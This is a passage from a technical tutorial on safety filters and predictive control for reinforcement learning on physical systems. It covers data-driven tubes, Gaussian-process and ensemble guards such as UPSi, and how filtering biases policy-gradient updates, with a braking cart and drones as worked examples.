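Actuator limits are harder to handle. The scheme treats them as chance constraints, so it occasionally commands more braking than the cart can produce. The cart then brakes less than K requires, and the error no longer follows the equation that R depends on. Köhler and Zeilinger note that strict input limits are possible if the disturbances are bounded or the system is stable without feedback. The cart is not stable without feedback, because a small error in speed makes its position drift further and further from the plan. The 1% figure for the cart is therefore approximate, though the approximation is good if commands rarely exceed the limit.

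### Designing the tube from data

Wabersich and colleagues give a six-step procedure for building the scheme from recorded measurements:

1. Fit a linear model by Bayesian regression, which also shows how uncertain each coefficient is.
2. Find a region that contains the true coefficients with a chosen probability, and compute the largest model error it allows.
3. Compute a probabilistic reachable set for the random noise.
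4. Compute a set that the accumulated effect of the model error can never leave, as long as the true coefficients are in the region from step 2.
5. Add the two sets together to get R, and tighten the limits by this amount.
6. Start with a terminal set that contains only the origin.

The probabilities from steps 2 and 3 multiply, so 99% for each gives about 98% overall. The model error needs separate treatment because it depends on the state and the action, and can push the state in the same direction at every step. With uncertain coefficients, the error grows without limit as the state does, so for step 2 Wabersich and colleagues assume that it stays bounded outside a large region around the permitted states.

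For six state variables and a 98% probability, the noise set in step 3 extends 3.9 standard deviations from the centre if the noise is Gaussian. Under the Chebyshev bound, which requires only the variance, it extends 17.3 standard deviations.

Two formulas in the paper by Wabersich and colleagues need care when coding the method. The noise region should use the inverse of the error's covariance matrix, as Hewing and colleagues have it, but Wabersich and colleagues print the matrix itself. They also give two scaling factors for the region in step 2. The correct one is the square root of the number of unknown coefficients. The other, √2, is too small for any model with more than two coefficients.

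A terminal set with a single point makes the guard very strict, but the set can grow while the machine runs. Every nominal state in an earlier plan has a known safe continuation. Because the nominal system is linear and the limits are convex, any weighted average of these states also has a safe continuation, which is the same weighted average of their continuations. Wabersich and colleagues therefore add the convex hull of all earlier planned states to the terminal set. If the original terminal set has more than one point, it is safer to take the hull of the original set and the planned states together, because an average of a state from each can otherwise fall outside both. The set grows only around paths that the guard has already planned, so a policy that moves to a new region benefits little from the larger set at first.

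They tested the scheme on a simulated car that was learning to follow a winding path on a narrow road. The car had to stay within one metre of the centre line. The guard planned 30 steps ahead, each a tenth of a second long, using a model and a 98% tube computed from 30 seconds of driving data. In its terminal states, the car was on the centre line, pointing straight ahead with no acceleration. The learner adjusted a simple control law between episodes by Bayesian optimisation, which has no safety guarantee of its own.

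Over the first 30 episodes, the unguarded car often left the road, while the guarded car never did. Each episode's cost covers 60 steps, so a 2% risk at every step would have put the guarded car off the road in about 36 of the 1,800 steps. The car was not always near the edge, which may explain part of the gap, but the result also suggests that the tube was larger than necessary.

Tightening reduced the sideways limit only from 1 metre to 0.87, but it reduced the limit on forward acceleration from 2 to 0.44 metres per second squared. More data would reduce the uncertainty about the model, so the limits could be somewhat looser.

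Wabersich and colleagues also repeated the learning process 100 times with and without the guard. The guarded learner stayed on the road, but on average it converged slightly more slowly and ended with a slightly higher cost. The guard corrected the final policy much less than the first one.

### Restarting from the measurement

A guard that ignores the measured state in its constraints cannot adjust them to disturbances, even favorable ones. For example, if the wind has slowed the cart, the real cart has more room than the nominal one, but the limits on the plan stay the same. Later schemes try to use this extra room.

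The simplest policy is to always restart and accept that the problem will sometimes have no solution. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (Joa, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli, 2023) does this for systems with noisy sensors. Its limits ensure that if one problem has a solution, the next has one with probability at least 1 − p_f. Over a task of T steps, the probability that every problem has a solution is then at least (1 − p_f)^(T−1). As with the risk of a violation, p_f has to be about 0.004% for a 99% chance of completing a 250-step task. In return, the method enforces the actuator limits strictly, which the certification scheme can't do for the cart.

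Other schemes restart only when the new problem has a solution, and otherwise continue from the nominal state. This always leaves a feasible option, but makes the probabilities harder to justify. Suppose a guard last restarted ten steps ago, with a plan that then had a 99% chance of being safe at each step. It has not restarted since because the new problems had no solution, which tends to happen after unfavourable gusts. These runs are therefore an unlucky sample, and the 99% cannot be assumed to still hold for them. Köhler and Zeilinger find this mistaken assumption in several published proofs.

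Their own scheme lets the solver start anywhere on the line between the old nominal state and the measured one:

n₀ = (1 − λ) · (predicted nominal state) + λ · (measured state), with λ between 0 and 1.

Setting λ = 0 gives indirect feedback, so a solution always exists if the first problem had one. Any larger λ shrinks the known part of the error. If R is symmetric and convex, and the noise distribution is symmetric with a single peak, shrinking that part can't reduce the probability that the error stays in R, so the guarantee from time zero still holds.

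The symmetry condition makes R bound errors in both directions, although only errors towards the wall matter for the cart. This increases the cart's margin from 2.8 to 3.1 centimetres. The condition is still necessary in practice. In one of Köhler and Zeilinger's simulations, the scheme violated its chance constraint when they used a one-sided set.

The table gives each method's cost, relative to a fixed linear feedback rule, on a simple stock-control problem over 10,000 noise sequences. The constraint had to hold at least 80.6% of the time.

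| Method | Relative cost | Constraint held |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect feedback | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| Solver chooses between restarting and continuing | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| Solver chooses any point between them | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| Restart whenever feasible | 153.0% | 93.5% |

The extra freedom reduced the cost by only one percentage point. Restarting at every opportunity was much worse because it set the error, and therefore K's correction, to zero. The controller could then use only the planned part of the action, which was limited to ±0.25, although the full action could go up to ±1.

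Teutsch and Leibold also restart whenever they can, with the opposite result. Over 1,000 simulated runs, their controller's average cost was 2.29% higher than that of a controller that knew the system exactly, and 8.53% higher when restricted to indirect feedback. In their scheme, the safety margin grows with the number of steps since the last restart, so each restart loosens the limits again. Under indirect feedback, the margin eventually reached its maximum and stayed there.

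Their guarantee instead bounds the probability of a violation given the last measurement from which the controller could restart. By Köhler and Zeilinger's argument, such conditional probabilities need not match the stated figure over whole runs. The simulations can't show whether they do, because the controller never broke a limit, although its constraints allowed a 10% risk. Its margins for model error were probably large enough to hide any effect.

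Other recent work keeps the nominal state. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves recursive feasibility in the same way as indirect feedback. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) extends the approach to nonlinear models with unbounded noise. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) also uses the shifted plan, but its constraints apply jointly to the whole run instead of to each step, which suits a designer who wants to limit the risk per episode. The extra computation happens before the machine runs, so the guard's problem is no harder to solve online.

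## Using the guard when the model is learned or wrong

The schemes for handling disturbances assume that the designer knows how large the disturbances are, and the safety guide assumes an exact linear model with no disturbances. A designer who estimates the model from data can't rely on either assumption, and choosing a smaller tolerance ε does not compensate for that.

### Noise and model error

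Suppose the cart's brakes have worn, so that full braking slows it by 1.8 metres per second squared instead of the 2 in the model. Each braking step then removes 0.02 metres per second less than planned, and after five steps the cart is 0.10 metres per second too fast. Random gusts with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres per second per step would partly cancel out, so their combined effect after five steps has a standard deviation of only about 0.045 metres per second.

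Gusts are aleatoric uncertainty, or randomness in the system itself. The wrong brake figure is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance about the system. More data can correct the brake figure but can't remove the gusts.

The guide's ε covers only the random draw of the first action, not errors in the model. Suppose a cart with worn brakes is 0.61 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 0.9 metres per second. It can stop in time only if its first acceleration is at most 0.5, but the guide still uses the limit of 1 that applied before the brakes wore. For a proposal of N(1, 0.5²) and ε = 0.01, the guide returns about N(0.534, 0.181²) and calculates a 0.5% chance of passing the wall, when the true chance is 57%.

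A stricter tolerance barely changes this. With the multiplier for a 0.004% risk, the true chance is still 55%. It never falls below one half for this proposal, because the guide keeps the mean above 0.5 however small ε is. Correcting the brake figure in the model works, but the guard then needs H = 7 because weaker brakes take one more step to stop the cart.

A learned model should therefore come with an estimate of its error. Schoellig and colleagues compare how different kinds of model estimate their error, and warn that Bayesian linear regression, the method behind the tubes designed from data, is "overconfident if the basis is misspecified". For example, if the brakes fade at high speed and the model has no term for fading, more data will shrink the estimated error even though the model is still wrong.

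### Gaussian-process guards

A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from measured points without requiring a fixed list of terms. It gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ at every new point. σ is small near the measurements and grows further away.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extends a 2018 method. Its planner chooses its own actions instead of correcting a policy's, but every plan must return the system to a safe set. The next state is modeled as h(s, a) + g(s, a), where h is a known approximate model and g is its unknown error. They learn g with a Gaussian process.

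The method assumes that the true error stays within βσ of the estimate μ at every point the planner uses, with probability at least 1 − δ. Theory gives a suitable β if g belongs to the class of functions defined by the Gaussian process's kernel and the designer knows a bound on how complex g is within that class. The kernel sets how similar a function's values at nearby points should be.

The planner represents the possible states at each step by an ellipsoid. It computes the next ellipsoid as follows:

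1. Linearise h at the centre of the present ellipsoid and apply the result to the whole ellipsoid.
2. Shift the centre by the estimated error μ.
3. Widen the region by βσ, to allow for errors in that estimate.
4. Widen it again to allow for states away from the centre, using bounds on how fast g and the slope of h can change.
5. Enclose everything in a new ellipsoid.

Repeating this gives a region for every planned step. To add two ellipsoids with shape matrices Q₁ and Q₂, the planner uses the enclosing ellipsoid (1 + 1/c)Q₁ + (1 + c)Q₂, with c = √(tr Q₁ / tr Q₂). In one dimension, this adds the two radii. Errors therefore accumulate as if they pushed in the same direction, which is appropriate for a wrong brake figure. A feedback rule that steers back towards the centre slows the growth of the regions.

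All the ellipsoids must stay within the limits, and the last must lie in a safe set where a known backup controller can take over. Koller and colleagues could not prove that a new plan always exists. When the solver fails, the machine therefore falls back on its last successful plan, as in the filters of Wabersich and Zeilinger, and then on the backup controller.

This gives a stronger guarantee than the safety guide's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine never breaks a limit, however long it runs. The risk does not accumulate because the model error g is one fixed function. If the confidence bounds contain it, they protect every plan, whereas a guard against noise faces a new draw at each step. (The guarantee assumes that the system itself has no noise, only its measurements.)

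Koller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum with two state variables and a simulated cart and hinged pole with four. Four-step plans were best for exploring the pendulum's behaviour. One-step plans could barely leave the safe set, and five-step plans were too cautious because the ellipsoids had grown too large. On the cart, they compared the method with a planner that used chance constraints but had no safe return path. That planner crashed in many runs at every horizon tested, and almost always at five steps.

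The experiments did not fully meet the theory's conditions. Koller and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative. They also designed the backup controller from the true system, which isn't possible when the system is unknown. They limited the Gaussian process to 150 data points because its formulas use a matrix with a row for every point. At ten steps a second, the cart would collect that many in 15 seconds.

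Later guards reduce the computation but keep the assumption about the function class. Farger and colleagues' quadrotor controller uses a transformation that makes the motion linear, so it solves two convex problems per step instead of one nonlinear problem. Its guarantees cover only the next time step, and it has no proof of recursive feasibility.

### UPSi: planning only where the model is reliable

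Neural networks can learn from much larger datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* presents UPSi, a predictive safety filter from RWTH Aachen University and Forschungszentrum Jülich. It uses an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted means tend to agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little.

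UPSi separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It combines the five predicted variances into one estimate of the noise, Σ̄, and uses the spread of the five means, Σ̂, as an estimate of the model's ignorance. The certainty measure is the average of the diagonal entries of

G = Σ̄(Σ̄ + Σ̂)⁻¹.

With one state variable, the measure is the noise variance divided by the total variance. It is close to 1 when the networks' predictions agree and close to 0 when they differ by much more than the noise. Suppose the networks estimate that gusts change the cart's speed with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres per second, and the standard deviation of their means is 0.01. The measure is then 0.0004/0.0005, or 0.8.

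Every plan must stay where the measure is at least a threshold ξ, which the experiments set to 0.9 for two systems and 0.7 for the third. With one variable, a threshold of 0.9 allows disagreement of up to a third of the noise's standard deviation. UPSi would reject the cart's plan at 0.9 but accept it at 0.7.

The rule prevents model exploitation. A solver searches for any plan that satisfies the constraints, so if the model wrongly predicts that the cart can stop instantly from some unfamiliar state, the solver may choose a plan that passes through that state. Koller's method discourages such plans by widening their ellipsoids. UPSi forbids them, and its ellipsoids cover only the noise and the error from linearising the model.

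The rule has two weaknesses. Five networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction. The rule also averages its agreement measure over the state variables, so it can miss one that the model predicts badly. With the 12 variables of UPSi's drone test, near-perfect agreement on 11 would keep the average above 0.9 even if the measure for the twelfth were zero. A designer could fix the second weakness by setting a threshold for each variable.

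### What the theorem assumes

UPSi's Theorem 1 states that its ellipsoids contain every state the real system can reach under the planned actions. It needs the following conditions:

- The noise is bounded, and its bound is known.
- Wherever the certainty measure passes the threshold, the networks do not underestimate the noise.
- In the same region, the model's average prediction is correct.
- The system's average behaviour is smooth, and the designer knows how fast its slope and the noise level can change.

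The condition on the average prediction rules out the kind of error that the worn brakes cause. So the theorem shows how to build safe regions from a good model, but the certainty measure must be used to find where the model is good.

The wider method also needs an initial controller that keeps the system safe while it collects the first data. It assumes that the reliable region never shrinks during training, although retraining can make a network worse in places. A separate proof of recursive feasibility assumes that each new series of ellipsoids fits inside the old one, but showing this is a large part of what makes such a proof difficult.

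The team checked Theorem 1 on a simulated cart and pole, using a network trained on ample data. All 100,000 simulated paths stayed inside the predicted regions. This is good evidence that the calculation is correct, but the test covered only one starting state and one sequence of actions, and the required constants were known.

### What the team tested

The version that guarded a learning policy was simpler, and the team states that the changes break the formal guarantees:

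- It adds the variances of successive errors instead of their radii, and leaves out the linearisation error.
- It plans without feedback.
- Only the centre of each ellipsoid has to be in the reliable region.
- It estimates the terminal set from states where earlier plans succeeded.
- It uses slack, and follows an old plan when the solver fails. If that plan runs out, it carries out the policy's action unchecked.

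The simplified version adds variances, which makes the regions much smaller. For nine equal errors in one dimension, with no growth or feedback, it gives a radius three times that of a single error, while the full theory gives nine times.

The ellipsoids' nominal probabilities were 70% for the pendulum, 95% for the cart and 40% for the drone. The drone's figure is low because it is the probability that all 12 variables are inside the ellipsoid together. Its ellipsoid extends 3.2 standard deviations in each direction, which for Gaussian noise gives a 0.07% risk of breaking any single limit. The pendulum's extends 1.55 standard deviations, which gives a risk of about 6%.

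The pendulum had to swing up while avoiding part of the circle. The cart had to move one metre while balancing its pole, and the drone had to climb half a metre without tilting more than 10 degrees. The team compared UPSi with XMPSC, an ensemble-based filter that Gronauer and colleagues published in 2024, and with two unfiltered learners, MBPO and SAC. UPSi added its filter to MBPO, which trains its policy partly on data generated by a learned model. Each method had eight training runs per task.

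UPSi reached about the same returns as the other methods and broke the limits less often than XMPSC, especially with the cart and the drone. The paper plots both results as curves without giving counts, so the size of the reduction is hard to state precisely, but it gives numbers for the filters' behaviour. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest training run.

| Measure | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
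|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with no valid plan in training, UPSi | 11 (0.04%) | 382 (0.75%) | 430 (0.42%) |
| Steps with no valid plan in training, XMPSC | 142 (0.56%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 664 (0.65%) |
| Actions corrected in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions corrected in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Solving time per step, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |
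| Solving time per step, XMPSC | 0.25–0.96 s | 0.41–9.1 s | 4.7–37 s |

UPSi intervened more often than XMPSC and still found a valid plan more often. The likely reason, as the team suggests, is that its plans stayed where the model was accurate. The comparison slightly favours UPSi because the team tuned UPSi's settings by grid search but used published settings for XMPSC. A grid search needs many training runs, each of which could cause damage on real hardware.

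Speed is the larger obstacle, because a drone cannot wait ten seconds for its next action. For now, UPSi is suited to making simulated exploration safer, and perhaps to guarding slow machines with few state variables.

### Setting a margin from measured errors

Many engineers will prefer a simpler method. They run the machine, compare each measured state with the model's one-step prediction, and design the guard to tolerate errors as large as those they find. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did this for the predictive filter on their Crazyflie drones. In simulation, they started from random permitted states and applied random actions, and the largest prediction error was 0.0205.

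On the real drone, the largest error was 0.1267, but the data contained many outliers, so the mean plus three standard deviations, 0.0515, was used instead. The limits were also softened with slack.

Each of these figures is the length of an error vector that mixes metres, metres per second and radians. The drone's tilt limit was 0.25 radians, so if the whole error were in the tilt, the smaller figure would use up a fifth of that limit after one step and the larger figure half of it. Separate bounds for each variable would usually be less conservative.

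The cart shows how strongly one outlier can affect a guard. Suppose the largest measured speed error is 0.02 metres per second, and the guard allows for an error of that size towards the wall at every step. With H = 7, the highest acceptable first acceleration from 0.61 metres falls from 1 to 0.3. If a single reading shows an error of 0.05, that limit falls to −0.75, so the guard would make the cart brake where it could previously accelerate.

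Using the mean plus three standard deviations makes the margin less sensitive to one reading, but some real errors will exceed it. If the errors were Gaussian, this would happen about 0.1% of the time. Data with many outliers is not Gaussian, however, and for an arbitrary distribution the Cantelli inequality guarantees only that it happens at most 10% of the time.

Deleting outliers is safe only when the engineer knows their cause and has removed it. Even a faulty sensor reading matters if the fault can recur, because the guard plans from the measured state.

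### A procedure for trusting a model

A designer can combine these ideas as follows:

1. **Collect data near the limits.** Use a cautious backup controller, and include the hardest braking and turning the guard may need. If worn brakes lose 10% of their force, gentle braking at 0.5 metres per second squared produces an error of only 0.005 metres per second. A margin based on that error would allow the cart a first acceleration of about 0.8, although the true limit is 0.5.
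2. **Test on data that the model has not seen.** Record the error in each variable separately, with its sign, and group the errors by speed and action.
3. **Look for bias.** Over 50 hard-braking steps, independent gusts with a standard deviation of 0.02 average out to within about 0.003 metres per second. An average error of 0.02 therefore points to a wrong model. Correct the model before widening the margin.
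4. **Set the one-step margin.** The largest of 459 independent errors exceeds at least 99% of future errors, with 99% confidence. To cover all but 0.004% with the same confidence takes about 115,000 errors, or more than three hours of driving at ten steps a second. Errors at neighbouring steps are usually related, so the real requirement is higher.
5. **Check whole plans.** Start the model from recorded states, apply the recorded actions for H steps, and compare the results with what the machine did. If the real path leaves the predicted region more often than the design allows, the one-step errors are accumulating faster than assumed.

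The same comparison should continue at every step once the guard is running. If a margin covers 99% of errors, about 2.5 errors in 250 steps should exceed it. If the errors are also independent, eight or more would exceed it in only about 0.4% of 250-step runs, so a count that high is good evidence that the margin is too small.

The cart's predicted stopping point can give an earlier warning. If the brakes are worn, this point moves closer to the wall each time the guard replans, even while the cart is braking fully. Frequent use of slack or old plans is also a warning, though a horizon that is too short can also cause this. With an ensemble, the most serious sign is a large measured error where the networks agree, because the certainty measure has then failed.

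In any of these cases, the machine should switch to the backup controller while it can still stop even with the worst errors measured so far. The designer can then correct the model or widen the margin before learning resumes.

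## Training the policy behind the guard

The safety guide protects the machine while the base policy learns, but the policy also has to learn from the corrections, or it will go on needing them. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore choose the policy's parameters θ to maximise

E[ r(s, a) − β d(π_safe(· | s), π_θ(· | s)) ].

Here π_θ(· | s) is the distribution that the base policy proposes in state s, π_safe(· | s) is the distribution that the guide returns, d is a distance between the two, and β is the weight of this correction penalty, which was 1.5 for the quadrotor. The average is over the states and actions of the guarded policy.

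### Measuring the correction

The distance compares the means and the covariances separately:

d = ‖μ_safe − μ_θ‖² + ‖Σ_safe − Σ_θ‖².

In the example of the cart at 0.61 metres, the guide corrects N(1, 0.5²) to about N(0.534, 0.181²). The means differ by 0.466, and the square of this difference contributes 0.217 to the distance. The squared difference between the variances, 0.25 and 0.033, adds 0.047. The distance is therefore 0.264, and the penalty is about 0.40. If the policy proposes N(2, 0.5²) instead, the penalty rises to about 2.3.

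Pfrommer and colleagues chose this distance for its numerical properties, and their proof would also work with other distances, including the KL divergence. The choice matters in practice because the formula adds quantities with different units. Measuring the cart's acceleration in centimetres per second squared instead of metres per second squared would multiply the first term by ten thousand and the second by a hundred million. Rescaling every action to a range such as −1 to 1 before choosing β is safer.

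The distance also shrinks when the policy explores less. A proposal of N(1, 0.1²) still exceeds the cart's limit half the time, and the KL divergence of its correction is still 1.02, but the squared distance falls from 0.264 to 0.009. This is partly reasonable, since the narrower proposal exceeds the limit by less, but it lets the policy avoid most of the penalty without lowering its mean.

### A mismatch between the actions and the gradient

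A policy gradient multiplies each return by the gradient of the action's log-probability, known as the score. For a Gaussian policy with mean m and standard deviation s, the score of action a with respect to m is (a − m)/s². The scores average to zero when actions are sampled from the policy itself, so adding a constant to every return doesn't change the average update.

With the guide in place, the executed actions no longer follow the base policy's distribution. Pfrommer and colleagues describe their estimator as similar to the ordinary one "with an added term for the safety penalty", which suggests that they score the executed actions under the base policy. They do not work out how this affects the updates, but their formulas can be used to calculate the effect for the cart. The executed actions average 0.534, so the average score for the mean is (0.534 − 1)/0.25 = −1.86 instead of zero.

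Suppose every return from this state is +10, whatever the cart does. The average update is −18.6, which moves the mean towards safety. If every return is −10, the average update is +18.6, which moves the mean towards the wall. The two cases could be the same task with a different constant added to the reward, and adding a constant does not change the best policy when all episodes have the same length. Without a baseline, the sign of the return determines whether the policy moves towards safety.

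In the quadrotor experiment, every reward is negative. The drone loses 0.01 for each unit of height and of sideways distance, and more if it crashes. The mismatch would therefore push the policy away from the guide's corrections. This effect was probably small, since a drone hovering one unit from its target has a discounted return of only about −0.2. If the score were the same as the cart's average, that return would move the mean by +0.37.

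Pfrommer and colleagues briefly argue that the mismatch disappears as training progresses, because an optimal policy needs no corrections. This is true at the optimum, but the policy needs updates in the right direction to get there.

### Why the penalty needs its own derivative

The obvious implementation, which subtracts the penalty from the reward and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged, raises the guide's proposed acceleration when it should lower it. The penalty of 0.40 for proposing too much acceleration enters the return as −0.40, and multiplying that by the average score of −1.86 gives +0.74.

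To remove this error, the learner subtracts a baseline from each return, which is an estimate of the average return from the present state. But this also cancels the present penalty, which is the same for every action the controller might draw because the guide computes its correction before the draw. The penalty would also cancel if the scores averaged zero, as they should.

The learner must therefore differentiate the penalty directly with respect to the proposed mean and spread. Raising the cart's proposed mean slightly raises the corrected mean 0.43 times as much and slightly narrows the corrected distribution. The distance grows by 0.55 per unit increase in the proposed mean, so the penalty contributes −1.5 × 0.55 = −0.83 to the update, which lowers the mean as intended. Treating the corrected distribution as fixed gives −1.40, which has the right sign and does not require the solver's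 derivatives. Differentiating the penalty but also leaving it in an uncorrected return gives −0.83 + 0.74 = −0.09, because the two terms nearly cancel.

Penalties at later steps do belong in the return, because the present action affects which states the machine reaches.

The rewards also need a correction. Suppose the return rises by 1 for each extra metre per second squared of acceleration that the cart carries out. Since the corrected mean moves 0.43 times as far as the proposed one, the correct gradient is 0.43. The table compares four ways of estimating it.

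| Score used in the update | Average push if every return is −10 | Estimated gradient (correct value 0.43) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy's score of the executed action, no baseline | +18.6 | 0.13 |
| The same, with a baseline | 0 | 0.13 |
| Base policy's score of the matching uncorrected draw | 0 | 0.36 |
| Corrected distribution's score of the executed action | 0 | 0.43 |

The matching draw uses the same random number z as the executed action, so if the controller executes 0.534 + 0.181z, the matching draw is 1 + 0.5z. Scoring the matching draw removes the constant push and leaves only a small error here, without differentiating the solver. The corrected distribution's score is exact, but it requires the derivatives of the guide's output with respect to the proposal. Reweighting the executed actions by their probability under the base policy is a poor alternative, because the corrected distribution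 is so much narrower than the base policy that the weights have infinite variance.

For the safety guide, a sound update therefore has four steps:

1. Record the proposed and corrected distributions, the executed action, z and the reward.
2. Add up the discounted rewards minus the later penalties, and subtract a baseline.
3. Multiply the result by the corrected distribution's score, or by the base policy's score of the matching draw.
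4. Subtract β times the derivative of the present distance.

### Treating a filter as part of the environment

A filter that corrects actions after they are sampled avoids most of this trouble, because the learner can treat the filter as part of the environment. Suppose the learner sends an acceleration of 1.4, the filter changes it to 1, and the learner observes the resulting reward and state. This is equivalent to controlling a cart that responds to 1.4 in the same way as to 1.

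The learner then has to store the action it drew, 1.4, not the one the cart executed. The drawn actions come from the policy's own distribution, so their scores average zero. Storing the executed actions would bring back the bias, because those actions average 0.80 and their scores average −0.80.

Gros and colleagues prove that computing the score at the action drawn before filtering gives an unbiased gradient for the filtered policy. The filtered distribution has no ordinary density, because many draws land on the same point on the boundary, so they start with a smooth approximation of the filter that maps different draws to different actions. This approximation changes the density by a factor that does not depend on θ, so the factor drops out and the score equals that of the original draw. They then let the approximation approach the real filter.

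The result extends to filters based on MPC if any additional cost in the filter's problem does not depend on θ. A multi-step filter does not meet this condition, because it compares its plan with the actions the policy would propose later. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a one-step filter during training, which avoids the problem. The safety guide also fails the condition, because its correction depends on the proposal's mean and spread. This dependence is why scoring the matching draw gives 0.36 rather than 0.43.

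With a filter, the designer can also subtract the penalty from the reward. The penalty now depends on the draw. It is larger for a draw of 1.4 than for 1.1, and zero for safe draws. For a penalty of 1.5 times the squared correction, the average update to the cart's mean is −0.60, exactly the derivative of the average penalty.

### Which action to store

Whether to store the action the policy proposed or the one executed after filtering depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy methods, such as policy gradients, learn only from actions drawn from the current policy, so they must store the proposed action. Off-policy methods can learn from any recorded action, so they can store either one, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain. Storing the executed action amounts to treating the filter as an expert that the policy can learn from.

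Both options have drawbacks for off-policy methods. Most of these methods train a critic, a network that estimates the long-run return of each action in each state. If the learner stores proposed actions, action aliasing means that the training data give no basis for rating 1.1 above 3. If the learner stores executed actions, the data contain no accelerations above 1, so the critic's estimates for those accelerations are unreliable and the policy may move towards them. The learner must also filter the next action whenever it computes a target for the critic, which requires solving the filter's problem again.

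Gros and colleagues show that for policies that output a single action, the gradient is generally biased if the critic evaluates executed actions but the learner updates the policy as though the filter had not changed them. Multiplying the gradient by the derivative of the filtered action with respect to the proposed one removes this bias. For the cart, that derivative is zero whenever the filter intervenes, so the corrected gradient is unbiased but provides no information about how to improve the policy.

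*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* compares placing the filter in the environment with placing it inside the policy. It proves that both approaches have the same best achievable return. For algorithms that sample actions and estimate only the value of each state, the updates are also identical at every iteration. The approaches differ for policies that output a single action. In tests on four simulated tasks, placing the filter in the environment worked clearly better on three, and some runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge.

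Adding a penalty changed this result. The paper tests two penalties for a filter inside the policy. One is a direct penalty on the distance between the proposed and executed actions, and the other uses a second critic, trained to predict all future corrections. The direct penalty depends only on the current step, and can bring an action to the edge of the safe set but not into its interior. The second critic did better on the three tasks where safety and performance mostly agreed. On every task, at least one of the two matched or beat a filter in the environment with a penalty in the reward. But differentiating the filter made training take 3 to 12 times as long, so it is better to start with the filter in the environment.

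Penalties can also reduce the return. In a navigation task where the shortest path ran close to obstacles, every penalty did so slightly for policies that sampled their actions. One likely reason is that a Gaussian centred near a limit always produces some samples beyond it. These samples incur the penalty even when the mean is ideal, so the policy keeps a larger distance than the task requires.

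The filter can also screen the states where training episodes begin. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues redrew each random starting state until the filter could find a plan from it. In their simulated drone task, policies trained with the filter and these safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than policies trained with neither. They also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200 out of a possible 250. With the correction penalty also included, each training step took about five times as long to compute, so needing fewer steps matters most when experience comes from a real machine.

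### Whether a guard lowers the best achievable return

Unbiased updates do not guarantee a good final policy, because the guard might rule out the best behaviour. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal filter does not reduce long-run performance below that of the best policy that is always safe.

Their starting point is the largest invariant set within the limits. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in this set. A perfect filter has two properties:

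- It always returns a safe action.
- It returns every safe action unchanged.

The filter can replace an unsafe action with any safe action, not necessarily the closest one. The filtered decision process is the original task with this filter built in, so the reward and the next state depend on the filtered action.

The theorem has three parts. First, the system stays in the largest invariant set throughout training, whatever the learner proposes. Second, a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges on the filtered task. Third, if a policy's return in the filtered task is within some margin of the best possible, its return when run through the same filter is within that margin of the best return of any policy that never fails.

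The first part follows from the definition of the filter, given that every episode starts in that set. The second holds because the filtered task is an ordinary task with bounded rewards and fixed rules. The algorithm's other requirements, such as trying enough different actions, must still hold.

The third part follows from comparing the best choice in each task. In the filtered task, the learner can propose any action, but the filter turns unsafe proposals into safe actions and leaves safe proposals unchanged. The best result over all proposals is therefore the best result over all safe actions. This is true in every state, so the two tasks have the same optimal value. For the cart, allowing proposals of 1.1 and 3 neither improves nor worsens what the learner could achieve with 1.

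The theorem doesn't require a correction penalty, but it doesn't cover learning speed, so a penalty may still help a learner that receives the same reward for many different proposals. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found that penalising each intervention improved training on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor. They also found that, averaged over five learning algorithms, replacing an unsafe action with some other safe action worked better than replacing it with the closest safe one. This fits the theorem, which allows any safe replacement.

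### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly around a circle without crossing a wall.

A perfect filter could not be computed for a system with 40 or more observed variables, so a fallback policy was trained to keep the car safe and a network was trained to estimate how safe each state was. One filter used the network's estimate. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and approved the action only if the car came almost to a stop without a violation. A stopped car is safe in both tasks, so the nearly stopped states act as a terminal set.

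Both filters guarded soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy learner. The baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits violations in expectation. Each method had five training runs, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

The simulation-based filter had no violations in any run. The network-based filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On Goal, both filtered learners reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. On Circle, the simulation-based filter led to faster learning and a clearly higher final return than the other methods. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed drives an unfiltered learner into the wall, and that the filter keeps the learner from wasting experience on those attempts.

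These results show that a good filter need not hurt learning, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem, because neither filter was perfect and nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks. The two filters also led to different returns on Circle, so the choice of filter affected performance. Training the fallback policy took two million simulated steps, 20 times the number used for Goal, and the violation counts cover only the later training of the task policy, so someone without a good simulator could not copy this approach safely.

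### Two different comparisons

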